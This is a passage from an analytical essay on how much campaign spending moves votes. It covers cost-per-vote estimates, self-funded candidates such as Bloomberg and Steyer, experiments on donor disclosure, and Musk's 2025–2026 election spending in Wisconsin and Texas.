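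Senate races are even more balanced. In Sides and colleagues' data, the average county in a Senate race got about 1,760 Democratic advertisements and 1,640 Republican ones in the last two months. The difference of 120 advertisements would move the result by about a twentieth of a point. Either candidate might have lost several tenths of a point by not advertising, but someone who looked only at total spending would not see this effect because the two sides' advertisements nearly cancel out.

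However, rivals' replies can't explain why Kalla and Broockman's experiments found little or no persuasion. The experiments chose individual voters at random, so an opposing campaign couldn't tell who had received a visit and couldn't reply to those voters alone.

Falling marginal returns also account for some of the variation. Jacobson found that a formula based on the logarithm of spending fitted House results better than a straight line. For challengers in 1978, the formula was roughly

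vote share = constant + 3.6 × ln(spending)

with other factors held equal. Each doubling of spending then adds 3.6 × ln 2, or about 2.5 points. A challenger could gain the first 2.5 points by going from $50,000 to $100,000. Someone already at $500,000 would need another $500,000 for the same gain, so each vote would cost ten times as much. Selection probably inflates the 3.6, but the slowdown would remain even if the true number were much smaller.

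This helps explain why French and British candidates seem to get so much for their money. They are spending their first few thousand euros, whereas an American Senate campaign may already have bought thousands of advertisements. Bekkouche and colleagues also find falling returns in their data, and think this is one reason American studies find such small effects. Broberg and colleagues similarly explain that the French rules had no effect in town elections because candidates spend more there.

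Television is a partial exception. Sides and colleagues found little sign of falling returns except at very high levels of advertising, and even there more advertisements seemed to win some votes. But in races with that much advertising, the two sides usually match each other, so there is little evidence of what a very rich donor could achieve by advertising at saturation level against an opponent who hardly advertised at all.

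Campaigns also exhaust the cheapest methods first. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite estimates of $30 to $50 per vote for door-to-door canvassing and volunteer phone calls that get supporters to the polls. A donor with a billion dollars can't buy 20 million votes at that price, because there aren't enough volunteers or enough supporters who would otherwise stay at home. Further votes have to come from more expensive methods, such as commercial phone banks and mail, which cost about $100 to $200 per vote.

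The effect of campaign spending seems to vary most with how much voters already know about the candidate. Spending helps most when the candidate is a new challenger, is running in a primary or is seeking an office such as state treasurer, and least when the candidate is a president or a long-serving member of Congress. It can introduce a candidate to voters, but only once. A very rich donor would probably get more for each dollar by backing obscure candidates for minor offices than by trying to elect a president.

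Incumbents can still gain more than challengers from a system with a lot of money in it. Suppose $100,000 wins a challenger two points and an incumbent only one. If the challenger raises $100,000 and the incumbent raises $300,000, the incumbent gains three points and the challenger two. Weschle uses this difference between the effect of each extra dollar and the effect of all the money a candidate spends to explain why challengers' money often looks more effective, while higher spending limits in Brazil helped incumbents.

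### What would two points cost?

Suppose five million people vote in a state, and a candidate expects to lose 49% to 51%. To win 51% to 49%, the candidate needs 100,000 voters to switch sides. The table uses the prices per vote from Sides and colleagues, which are based on 2016 advertising costs. The last column divides two points by their estimate of the effect of 100 extra advertisements.

| Race | Price per vote | Cost of 100,000 votes | Extra advertisements needed in every media market |
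|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | $125 | $12.5 million | About 3,600 |
| Senator | $200 | $20 million | About 5,300 |
| President, in one state | $365 | $36.5 million | About 11,100 |

The low estimate is therefore $12.5 million and the high one $36.5 million. Mail gives a similar range. At 50 cents a leaflet, 100,000 votes would cost about $9 million if one leaflet in 175 changes a vote, and $40 million if one in 800 does. If the true effect is zero, no amount of mail would be enough. At one vote per 800 leaflets, sending one leaflet to each of the five million voters would win only 6,250 votes, so the campaign would have to send each voter 16, and the sixteenth would have to work as well as the first.

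The presidential figure is doubtful for a similar reason. A lead of 11,100 advertisements over two months is more than 170 a day in each market. The largest lead either party had in any county in the five presidential elections that Sides and colleagues studied was about 10,500, and nobody knows whether advertising would still work at the same rate beyond that. For governor, 3,600 advertisements is within the range campaigns have reached, though it is about twice what an average party ran in total.

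These costs also assume that the opponent doesn't respond. The candidate for governor must outspend the opponent by $12.5 million, so if the opponent spends another $10 million, the cost rises to $22.5 million. A super PAC would also pay more for airtime. Yet even several times these sums would be small for the biggest donors of 2026. Musk's $445 million would cover the cost of a Senate race in 22 states of this size if opponents didn't respond.

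Spending $20 million on a Senate candidate changes who wins only if the candidate would otherwise have got between 48% and 50% of the vote, even if the opposing side doesn't increase its spending in response. Donors can't know in advance exactly which races will be that close, so they would have to fund several to change the result in one.

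## Why do most candidates who pay for their own campaigns lose?

Rich people can also run for office themselves. This removes the risk that a politician will take their money and then let them down, but they still have to win over voters. The most expensive attempt was Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Bloomberg, who founded a financial information company and was mayor of New York from 2002 to 2013, had a fortune of about $58 billion. He spent more than $1 billion in just over three months, and the only contest he won was in American Samoa.

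### Bloomberg's billion-dollar campaign

Bloomberg entered the race on November 24, 2019, long after most of his rivals. That was too late for the four states that voted in February, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Money Matters But It Doesn't Decide*. He skipped them and concentrated on Super Tuesday, March 3, when more than a third of the delegates who choose the nominee were at stake.

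Michael Bloomberg refused donations, which kept him out of the debates in December and January because the party invited only candidates with enough individual donors. He relied on advertising instead. His campaign spent $188 million in its first five weeks, including $132 million on television. It later paid $10 million for a one-minute Super Bowl advertisement, and hired 500 people at $2,500 a month to promote him on social media and in texts to their contacts. Siegel and Kim, of ABC News, reported that he had about 2,400 staff.

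Bloomberg's spending seemed to work at first. He rose from about 3% in national polls when he entered to about 15% in mid-February, before competing in any state or debate. On January 31 the party dropped its donor requirement for debates, and he then qualified through his poll numbers for the February 19 debate in Nevada. Advertising probably explains most of his rise, but moderate Democrats were also looking for an alternative to Joe Biden, who had done badly in the first two states, with 14% in Iowa and 8% in New Hampshire.

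The debate went badly for him. As mayor he had supported stop-and-frisk, a policy under which police stopped and searched people on the street, and his rivals attacked him for it. Elizabeth Warren and Biden challenged him to lift the non-disclosure agreements of women who had complained of harassment at his company, and he refused. Some commentators called his performance one of the worst in the history of presidential debates.

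Bloomberg News, which Michael Bloomberg owns, reported from his official filing that he had put $935 million into his presidential campaign by the end of February 2020, including $474 million that month. On Super Tuesday he got about two million votes, or 13%. He withdrew the next day and endorsed Biden.

The debate was only one reason for Bloomberg's defeat, and he might well have lost even if it had gone well. He had entered the race because he doubted that the existing candidates could beat Donald Trump. But Biden won South Carolina on February 29 with 49% of the vote, and two other moderates, Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar, left the race over the next two days. Moderate voters now had an obvious alternative to Bloomberg.

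The party's rules made Bloomberg's result look even worse. A candidate generally needs 15% of the vote in a state or district to win any delegates there. In California, his 700,000 votes were only 12% of the total and earned him seven of the state's 415 delegates. Siegel and Kim counted 55 delegates for him overall, or roughly $18 million per delegate, based on the spending he had reported by then. His final spending total raises that figure to about $20 million.

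The table compares his spending and votes with those of some of his rivals. The spending totals come from *US President*, a page by VPAP, a group that tracks money in Virginia politics, and the votes cover the whole primary season.

| Candidate | Spent | Votes | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Steyer | $353 million | 259,000 | $1,364 |
| Michael Bloomberg | $1,121 million | 2,552,000 | $439 |
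| Elizabeth Warren | $131 million | 2,832,000 | $46 |
| Bernie Sanders | $216 million | 9,680,000 | $22 |

About half a million of Bloomberg's votes came from states that finished voting after he had withdrawn. Without them, the cost rises to about $560 per vote. Some of his supporters would have voted for a former mayor of New York without seeing any advertisements, so each extra vote he gained by spending cost more than these averages.

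These prices are not far above the $365 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for television in a presidential general election. Bloomberg's money may have worked about as well as campaign money usually does, but a nomination takes many more votes than he won. Biden won 19 million. At $439 each, that many votes would have cost Bloomberg $8.4 billion, even if the cost per vote had not risen as he won more.

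### Other expensive defeats

Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, did worse than Bloomberg in 2020. His best result was 11% in South Carolina, and he won no delegates. In 2026 he spent more than $200 million running for governor of California, where all candidates compete in one primary and the top two advance to the November election. He came third, behind the Democrat Xavier Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton, after months of polling level with Hilton (Washington 2026, *In California, a Former Biden Official Will Face Fox News Personality*). Steyer had never held elected office, so his spending may have won him much of his support, but it did not get him onto the November ballot.

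Meg Whitman, a former chief executive of eBay, ran for governor of California as a Republican in 2010. She won her party's nomination against another rich candidate who largely paid for his own campaign. She spent around $144 million of her own money and lost the general election by 13 points, according to an article reposted by Boone County Watchdog (2015), although Republicans did very well in that year's congressional elections.

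Two more Republican billionaires won nominations for governor in 2026 and then lost. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy put an estimated $36 million into his campaign (Gioino, 2026, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*) and lost to Amy Acton by 52% to 45%. He wasn't purely self-funded. Cameron names the investor Jeff Yass and his wife as his top backers. In Georgia, Rick Jackson lost to Keisha Lance Bottoms.

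These two defeats are weak evidence against self-funding, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans however they paid for their campaigns. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, began the year with $105.7 million in his campaign account and also lost. Candidates with many donors can also lose after spending on Bloomberg's scale. Kamala Harris spent well over $1 billion in 107 days in 2024 and lost, according to Roll Call's *The big-money bust may be a game changer* (2026).

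### How often do self-funders win?

Famous cases can mislead, so it is better to count all self-funded candidates. By September 2026, a record 69 candidates for federal office had each spent more than $1 million of their own money. *Self-Funders Are Still Terrible at Getting Themselves Elected* (Alfred, 2026) found that about two-thirds of them had already failed to reach the general election.

Earlier counts are similar. Steen found in *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006) that the vast majority of self-financed candidates lose. Adam Brown studied the 134 elections for governor between 1998 and 2006 in *Campaign Spending and Spurious Correlations* (2009). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *In age of campaign mega-groups, solo spenders still compete* describes a study of state elections in 2014.

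| Candidates | Own money | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| Governor, 1998–2006 | At least $50,000 | 24% won |
| Governor, 1998–2006 | At least $1 million | 20% won |
| State offices, 2014 | More than $100,000 | About 30% won |
| Federal offices, 2026 | More than $1 million | About a third reached the general election |

*Where Self-Funders Go Wrong*, an article by consultants in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, gives self-funders' success rates as 24% in 2012 and 12.5% in 2016. It also quotes Steen's finding that candidates' chances of winning tend to fall as they put in more of their own money. Self-funders, like incumbents, may spend most when they are at risk of losing, so this finding doesn't show that the money itself hurts them.

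The success rates are also less bad than they sound, because most candidates who aren't already in office lose. In a primary with six candidates, five lose however they pay for their campaigns. If the 69 self-funders of 2026 typically faced two equally strong rivals for a nomination, about two-thirds would have lost by chance alone.

Brown's success rates for self-funded candidates for governor leave out races in which both candidates self-funded, because one of them had to win. This is reasonable for comparing self-funders with other candidates, but it makes self-funders look less successful. Of the 25 candidates who put in at least $1 million, 15 faced an opponent who hadn't, and three of those 15 won. The other ten must have run against each other in five races, which five of them won. In all, eight of the 25 won, or 32%.

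About 64 candidates put $50,000 or more of their own money into their campaigns. Based on Brown's percentages, roughly 34 of them were running for open seats, 23 were challenging a sitting governor and the rest were sitting governors. If open-seat candidates win half the time and challengers beat governors one time in five, self-funders should have won about 16 of the 41 races where only one candidate self-funded, but they won about ten.

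Self-funders probably did worse than other candidates in their position, but with only six races, bad luck could explain much of the shortfall. A typical non-incumbent would also have lost most of these races.

### Why does money raised from others predict success better?

Candidates who raise the most from other people do much better. In Brown's data, the major-party candidate who raised more outside money won over 83% of the time. Many of these winners were governors seeking re-election, who find it easier both to raise money and to win, so the comparison needs to account for incumbency.

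*Does Money Buy Votes?* (Brown, 2013) studies elections from 1998 to 2008, controlling for incumbency, the governor's approval rating, both candidates' political experience and how the state voted for president. The table converts its main estimates into percentage points of the vote for each $1 million in a state of median size.

| Where the $1 million came from | Gain for a Democrat | Gain for a Republican |
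|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.46 points | 0.48 points |
| The candidate | 0.11 points | 0.20 points |

Only the estimates for money from other people are clearly different from zero. The gap between these and the estimates for candidates' own money is less certain, because the margins of error overlap. A few candidates put in such large sums that they could distort the results, so Brown also ran the analysis with the logarithm of spending, which gives them less weight. The estimates for candidates' own money were then very small, and the gap was much clearer.

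This is a puzzle if money wins votes by paying for advertisements, since a television advertisement works the same way whoever pays for it. Brown's answer is that fundraising mostly shows how strong a candidate already is. He describes a donor who gives only if

p × B > C

where B is what the donor gains if things go well, p is the chance that the gift brings this about, and C is the cost of the gift. A donor who wants access will back likely winners, and one who wants to change policy will back candidates in close races. Neither will give to a hopeless candidate, because p would be almost zero. The candidates who raise a lot are therefore those who would have done well anyway.

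Self-funders don't have to persuade donors that they can win. A candidate who has left a job to run for governor, and whose pride is at stake, may spend another million dollars of their own money when their chances are too poor for any donor to contribute. Brown found that 39% of inexperienced challengers gave their campaigns at least $50,000, compared with 13% of experienced challengers and 10% of sitting governors.

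Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Candidates for open seats have a much better chance than challengers, so they should need their own money less, but Brown found that 29% of them self-funded, compared with 30% of challengers. *Self-Funding of Political Campaigns*, a study in *Management Science*, found that self-funders raised less from individuals and interest groups, as Brown would expect. But it also found that they ran in more competitive elections, so many of them must have had some chance of winning.

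Inexperience may matter in ways that Brown didn't measure. The gap between the two kinds of money remained after he accounted for the offices candidates had held and how much of the state those offices covered. Steen told The American Prospect that campaigning is a skill that takes practice, and that many self-funders haven't even run a losing campaign. But practice doesn't always help. The businessman James Oberweis paid more than $8 million for three campaigns in Illinois between 2004 and 2014, with little success, according to InDepthNH.

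Brown's table probably overstates the effect of outside money, because donors choose strong candidates, and understates the effect of candidates' own money, because struggling candidates put in more of it. The true effect of spending $1 million is probably between the two estimates. An estimate by Sides and colleagues offers a rough check. They found that television advertising in a race for governor wins votes at about $125 each. At that price, $1 million buys 8,000 votes, or 0.4 points if two million people vote, which is within this range.

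If that is right, a self-funder's dollar has roughly the same effect as any other campaign dollar, but it comes without the popularity that candidates who raise a lot from donors usually have.

### Does raising money also build support?

Fundraising may build support as well as reveal it. A candidate who persuades 1,000 people to give even a small amount has 1,000 people who want the campaign to succeed, and some of them will volunteer or talk to their friends. InDepthNH describes this argument and points out that self-funders can skip fundraising and go straight to hiring staff and buying advertisements. Bloomberg did this. He paid people to text their contacts about him, but they were probably less convincing than unpaid supporters would have been.

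In the Niskanen Center's *How the money chase governs our elections*, the political scientist Danielle Thomsen also argues that people in politics widely treat money as evidence of a candidate's strength, and that most of its value comes from this signal rather than from communicating with voters. A candidate who raises $5 million from thousands of people has shown that they think the campaign is worth supporting, which a billionaire can't show by giving his own campaign $5 million.

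Logan Phillips, who runs the election forecasting site Race to the White House, also uses this signal. He told Gioino that his model counts donations from individuals but leaves out PAC money and self-funding. In 2026 this pointed towards James Talarico, the Democrat who raised more than any other candidate in the country and won the Texas Senate race by ten points. But his donors and voters may simply have liked him for the same reasons.

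It is hard to tell how much fundraising builds support and how much it only reveals support that already exists. The best test would compare equally popular candidates who did and didn't have to seek small donations. If those who had to seek them did better, billionaires could improve their chances by asking as many people as possible for $20.

Self-funders have occasionally beaten better fundraisers. In a 2014 Republican primary for a House seat in Florida, the businessman Curt Clawson defeated a state senate leader who had raised several times as much from donors as he had. According to the Brennan Center, she couldn't keep up with his personal wealth. The district was safely Republican, so the nomination almost guaranteed him the seat.

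### Do voters distrust candidates who pay their own way?

Some voters like self-funding. A city council candidate at a Steyer rally told News From The States that someone who pays for their own campaign is less likely to owe anything to a special interest, but he also wondered which interests had helped that person get rich.

Endres tested how voters react to self-funding in an experiment for *Self-financed candidates and how voters perceive them*, a 2012 master's report at the University of Texas. Democrats and Republicans thought less of candidates when told that the candidates were paying for their own campaigns, while independents rated self-funders above traditional candidates. General distrust of self-funders therefore can't explain why they lose. But partisans' lower opinion of them may hurt them in primaries, where most voters support the party and where most of the 2026 self-funders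 lost.

Self-funders may be less independent than some voters think. *Self-Funding of Political Campaigns* also found that self-funders' votes in Congress were more closely related to contributions from the affected interest groups than other members' votes were, especially among Republicans. One possible reason is that many self-funders lend money to their campaigns instead of giving it, and need donors to pay them back after they win. The finding is evidence against the Supreme Court's argument in *Buckley* that using one's own money makes a candidate less dependent on donors.

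Another explanation is that voters can still dislike a candidate whose spending has made him well known. Bloomberg's campaign fits this well. For nearly three months, most voters saw him only in his own advertisements, and he rose in the polls. Then they saw his opponents question him in a debate, and he lost despite more advertising. But one campaign can't show how much the debate mattered, especially since Biden recovered so soon afterwards.

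Approval probably matters more when voters have a good alternative, but self-funders can sometimes scare rivals away before the race begins. The political scientist Rhonda Wrzenski told KBIA, a Missouri radio station, that self-financing can reduce opposition and may work particularly well in primaries, although self-funders are less successful overall than candidates who raise money in the usual way. A study that only compared self-funders with the rivals who stayed in would not measure this advantage.

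### Self-funders who won

Bloomberg had already won three self-funded campaigns for mayor of New York. He spent about $74 million on the first, in 2001. Although he had long been a Democrat, he avoided the crowded Democratic primary by running as a Republican, and he won the nomination with only 48,055 votes, according to Wikipedia's *Electoral history of Michael Bloomberg*. In the general election he got about 745,000 votes, or 50.3%, at roughly $100 each, less than a quarter of what he paid per vote when he lost in 2020.

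Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, spent $62 million to become a senator for New Jersey in 2000 and $42 million to become its governor in 2005. He was the only winner among the four candidates for governor in Brown's study who put in $30 million or more. But one of the three losers was Doug Forrester, his opponent in 2005, so that race was certain to produce one self-funded winner and one self-funded loser.

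J. B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, spent about $171 million to become governor of Illinois in 2018. He beat the Republican governor, Bruce Rauner, another rich self-funder, by about 16 points. Whitman had spent a similar sum in another strongly Democratic state and lost by 13, and she would probably have needed far more to win. Pritzker had the advantage of being a Democrat in a good year for his party, with support from unions and party leaders, and he might have won with far less money.

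In Florida's 2010 primaries, two rich candidates spent similar amounts per vote, but only one won. According to *Breaking the Bank* (2010), a report by California's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC, Rick Scott spent $38 million of his own money, or $63.71 per vote, and won the Republican nomination for governor. Jeff Greene spent more than $20 million, or $70.64 per vote, and lost the Democratic nomination for senator.

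Scott went on to win the governorship by about one point. In 2018 he put roughly $64 million of his own money into a Senate race and won by 10,033 votes out of more than eight million. About 5,000 people switching sides would have reversed the result. At the $200 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for Senate races, persuading that many people would cost only about $1 million. Scott's money could therefore easily have decided the race, unless donors would have replaced it.

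## Do voters punish spending by billionaires when they can see it?

Rick Scott's voters could easily find out that he was paying for his own campaign. A billionaire who backs somebody else can often hide that support, and has good reason to if voters dislike candidates with very rich backers. Many Democrats think the November 2026 Senate race in Texas proved that voters do. The Republican, Ken Paxton, lost by 12 points after Elon Musk had spent more than $200 million to help him. The winner, James Talarico, said Texans had clearly told the world's first trillionaire that their state was not for sale, according to CBS News' *Talarico says his Texas Senate win sends message to Elon Musk* (2026).

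People use the word "backlash" for several things. Voters may turn against a candidate because of who is paying for the campaign. Opponents may name the donor to raise money and get their own supporters to the polls, which can work even if nobody changes sides. Politicians may also keep their distance from a donor because they fear losing votes. Any of these can happen without the others, and nearly all the experiments test whether voters turn against the candidate.

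### What happens when people learn who paid for an attack?

In these experiments, researchers show people an ad attacking a candidate and vary the information they give about who paid for it. An early one, Dowling and Wichowsky's *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), used an attack by a group that participants had never heard of. Participants who then saw information about the group's donors supported the attacked candidate more than those who didn't.

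Unknown groups have an advantage in running attack advertisements, which they could lose if voters learn who funds them. Voters tend to punish candidates who run such advertisements. In three experiments, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence?*, showed people the same attack with different sponsors. They found that a candidate can benefit when a party or an outside group makes the attack instead, and that the benefit was larger with a group. A donor who funds a super PAC can therefore pay for attacks that bring less backlash against the candidate than the campaign's own attacks would.

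*Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) tested the messages that tell viewers who paid for an advertisement. The 2,020 participants, recruited online, read about an invented state senate race and then watched a professionally made advertisement attacking the incumbent, Mike Erickson. Roughly 290 people saw each of the seven versions. The table shows the five versions reported in the paper.

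| Message at the end of the advertisement | Damage to Erickson's ratings |
|---|---|
| None | The baseline for comparison |
| A group called USA Forward paid | About the same |
| USA Forward paid and does not disclose its donors | About the same |
| USA Forward paid, with its top donors and what they gave | Less, but the difference could be chance |
| Erickson's opponent paid | Least, and clearly less than with no message |

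The attack lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale in every version, and only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. Naming the donors, who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each, made the group's attack about as weak as one from the opponent. People who saw the donors' names were also more likely to vote for Erickson than people who learned that the group kept its donors secret. So naming donors seems to take away some of a group's advantage, but it didn't make the attack backfire.

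These donors were invented, and a real name like Musk's might have a much stronger effect in either direction. The advertisement also criticised "special interests", which may have made everyone think about money before they saw who had paid for it.

Dowling and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, in which information about donors also weakened a group's attack. Groups funded by small donors did no better than groups funded by large ones once people knew where the money came from. If voters were punishing wealth, the small donors' groups should have done better. People may just trust a message less when they learn that somebody with an interest in the result paid for it.

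### Does the penalty last once voters know the candidates' parties?

Voters in a real general election know much more about the candidates than who funds them. A later experiment asked 390 people from states with ballot initiatives to choose between pairs of invented candidates for governor. Half of them saw only financial information, such as the average donation and the share of the money from the largest donor. This half was less likely to choose candidates who had a high average donation, depended heavily on one donor or raised most of their money outside the state.

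The other half of the participants saw the same information along with each candidate's party, ideology and experience. In this group, almost all the financial effects were too small to tell apart from zero. People still preferred candidates who had raised most of their money inside the state, but this preference was about a third as strong as in the first group. Few participants were Republicans, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences between the parties.

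Party loyalty seems to outweigh information about donors, much as it outweighs campaign contact. This suggests that backlash should be strongest in primaries and in races without party labels on the ballot. It also suggests that Musk should provoke more backlash as an outsider, as he was in Wisconsin, than in Texas, where he lives and has his business headquarters.

None of these experiments directly tested a race in which both sides have a billionaire. But the 390 participants were choosing between two candidates, so their choices depended on how the candidates differed. If each candidate depended on one huge donor, the two penalties should roughly cancel out. A candidate who attacks the other side's billionaire therefore gains only if voters think their own side's rich backers are less of a problem.

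That was easy to argue in Texas. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, spent $16.5 million supporting Talarico, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). This would have made Hoffman a very large donor in most Senate races, but it was about 7% of what Musk spent on Paxton.

### Musk's record as a donor

Musk first spent on this scale in 2024, when he put about $290 million into helping Trump and other Republicans. Trump won and made him head of DOGE, a task force for cutting federal spending. Trump might well have won without Musk, but anyone who gives a huge sum to the winner looks influential. Cameron (2026) recalls in *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* that people at the time thought Musk's influence was beyond doubt.

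In April 2025 Wisconsin held an election for its Supreme Court, with the court's liberal majority at stake. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to support the conservative, Brad Schimel. Musk travelled to the state and handed out two $1 million cheques at a rally. Democrats campaigned against him at least as much as against Schimel, and the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, won by ten points.

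The following month Musk said that he would "do a lot less" political spending in future, but that he would still spend if he saw a reason to.

*How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026) reported in mid-October that Musk had spent about $366 million on the midterms, $276 million of it since July. Filings released a few days later raised the total to $445.6 million up to October 14. Mesa lists America PAC, Musk's own super PAC, as the largest recipient, with $216 million, mostly for getting Republicans to vote. Next were the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, with $168 million, and its House counterpart, with $30 million.

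Counts of Musk's final total differ. Bloomberg News put it at $486 million, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), while *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) gives $515 million. Most of the difference is probably money that recipients report to states and not to the FEC. *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times count that included state filings and was already $28 million higher than the federal figure before Musk's last gifts became public. Porter also reports that Musk got $20 million back from his super PAC after the election.

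More than 99% of the traceable money Musk put into races with a known result went to races he lost, according to a Wired calculation from the day after the election, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk’s Money On Fire* (2026). His results look ordinary when counted by candidate. Porter cites a BBC count in which 44 of the 106 candidates he backed lost. Musk spent the most on a candidate who was in serious trouble, as one would expect of a donor trying to protect a majority.

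Porter quotes him as saying in November that he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much, but that the result might have been "much worse without that".

### Talarico's campaign against Musk

By October, Musk was funding much of the advertising against Talarico. On October 22, Talarico released an advertisement in which he stood in front of a wall of televisions, each playing a different attack on him that Musk had funded, and said that Musk was trying to buy the election. The forecaster Logan Phillips told Gioino that he had heard Republicans call it one of the best advertisements of the election.

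*Talarico on Musk's Money Dump* (Corky, 2026) reproduces a post in which the campaign said that Musk had paid for nearly all of the attacks. That was probably an exaggeration. Outside groups supporting Paxton bought about $239 million of advertising, and Musk's traceable gifts to those groups came to about $168 million, or 70% of that amount. His other spending in Texas went mainly to canvassing and turnout.

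Mesa notes that many voters admire Musk as an entrepreneur, and that the advertisement was about the danger of him buying the state, not about Musk himself. This focus was sensible if Talarico wanted votes from people who had supported Trump. The advertisement also gave voters a reason to distrust every attack on Talarico, whatever the attack was about. If it worked, each new advertisement that Musk paid for would have helped Talarico to some extent.

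### Did Musk's money hurt Paxton?

Paxton was trailing before most of Musk's money arrived. Texas Public Opinion Research's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters between August 21 and 24 and found Talarico ahead by 48% to 42%. Musk's super PAC had spent less than $250,000 on the race by early September, according to *Elon Musk super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas* (Hammann, 2026). Musk's two largest gifts came on September 9 and 23.

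Republicans had expected Paxton's campaign to be expensive. The Texas House impeached him in 2023 on allegations of bribery and corruption, although the state Senate acquitted him. In May 2026 he beat John Cornyn, a four-term senator, for the Republican nomination. Cornyn had warned that nominating Paxton could cost the party $150–200 million (Gioino 2026, *James Talarico wasn't born the last time a Democrat won*). Musk spent slightly more than that. This is another example of the selection problem, since Paxton's weakness as a candidate attracted the money.

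Republicans did badly almost everywhere in 2026, including in states where Musk spent little. The table compares Texas with four other states that Trump had won comfortably.

| Race | Trump's lead in 2024 | Result in 2026 | Swing to the Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | 14 points | Democrat won by 12 | 26 points |
| Ohio, governor | 11 points | Democrat won by 7 | 18 points |
| South Carolina, Senate | 18 points | Democrat won | More than 18 points |
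| Kansas, Senate | 16 points | Democrat won | More than 16 points |
| Iowa, Senate | 13 points | Democrat won | More than 13 points |

A swing as large as Ohio's would have been enough for Talarico to win. The remaining eight points may partly reflect a backlash against Musk, but Paxton's own record could also explain them. Ohio is an imperfect comparison because its Republican candidate, Vivek Ramaswamy, was a billionaire who partly funded his own campaign.

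The Texas governor's race is a closer comparison. The August poll had the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, seven points ahead of Gina Hinojosa, but he lost, so the race moved by more than seven points towards the Democrats after August. The Senate race moved by six. Musk gave Abbott about $5.5 million, compared with more than $200 million spent on Paxton. Paxton should have lost more ground than Abbott if Musk's spending had badly hurt him, and less if it had helped him a lot, but the two seem to have lost similar amounts.

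This test is rough. The poll's margin of error is 3.3 points for each candidate and about twice that for a lead, so it could miss an effect of several points. Hinojosa also campaigned against Musk's donations, so a backlash might have hurt both Republicans.

Voters had other reasons to abandon the Republicans. In *Texas General Election 2026* (2026), a poll of 3,625 likely voters taken around the start of October, 55% disapproved of Trump's performance as president. *How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas* (Mesa, 2026) cites a large national survey in which about nine in ten voters considered the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Talarico's strategist gave Mesa several explanations for the win, including positive television advertisements that introduced him before the attacks began. Yet 56% of voters in the Texas poll viewed the Democratic Party unfavourably,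 compared with 53% for the Republicans, so Talarico must have won over many people who disliked his party.

### Should $200 million have been enough?

The earlier estimates of the price of a vote seem to suggest that Musk's spending should have been enough to bring Paxton level. Paxton was six points behind in August, so he needed to win three points of the vote from his opponent, or 300,000 votes if ten million people voted. Sides and colleagues estimated a price of $200 per vote in Senate races, which would put the total at $60 million. Musk spent more than three times as much, and Paxton fell further behind.

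But the $200 estimate applies only to advertising beyond what the opponent has, and Paxton may not have had much more of it than Talarico. Talarico had outspent him on the air for months, and by early September had raised $72 million to Paxton's $16.8 million. If the outside groups paid twice the candidates' price for each television slot, their $239 million bought only as much airtime as a candidate could have bought for about $120 million. Advertising has also become more expensive since 2016, the year the $200 estimate is based on.

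Even a clear advertising lead might not have been enough for Paxton to win. He would have needed to run about 8,000 more advertisements than Talarico in every media market to gain three points, and about 16,000 more than Talarico to gain the six points he needed to tie. A lead of 16,000 is about 50% larger than the largest in any county in the presidential elections that Sides and colleagues studied.

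So Paxton's defeat can be explained without a backlash. One would expect it if advertising has small effects, the other side can afford to reply and the candidate is unpopular in a bad year for his party. Phillips told Gioino that the money "didn't make a dent", but he was interpreting the result, not estimating what would have happened without the money. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate yet. Because Texas has many media markets, comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a market border could provide one.

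### Was Wisconsin different?

Wisconsin is a better place to look for backlash, since Musk came from outside the state and its judicial ballots carry no party labels. Five months after Trump carried the state by about one point, Crawford won by ten. That swing is not strong evidence of a reaction against Musk, because the liberal candidate for the same court won by 11 points in 2023, when Musk was not involved.

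Turnout was much higher in 2025, but it rose on both sides.

| Wisconsin Supreme Court election | Liberal candidate | Conservative candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.02 million votes | 0.82 million votes |
| 2025 | 1.30 million votes | 1.06 million votes |
| Increase | 27% | 30% |

Schimel got more votes than the winner had in 2023 and still lost by ten points. Musk's money and fame may have brought out many extra conservatives while his presence brought out almost as many extra liberals. If so, the backlash was real, but it mainly affected turnout, and few people changed sides. Alternatively, Trump's return to office may have made both sides more eager to vote, and Musk may have hardly mattered.

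Other elections held on the same day suggest that Wisconsin was not unusual. In two special elections for House seats in Florida, Republicans won by about 15 points in districts that Trump had carried by 30 or more. Both districts swung further towards the Democrats than Wisconsin did. Special elections often produce large swings because few people vote in them, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that Schimel lost because of Musk.

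### Do opponents gain from naming the donor?

A rich enemy helps campaigns raise money, and Democrats planned to use Musk that way. When he began spending heavily in September 2026, they said they would try to make him a target for criticism in close races. Talarico told supporters that his campaign was fighting Goliaths, and he raised far more money than Paxton.

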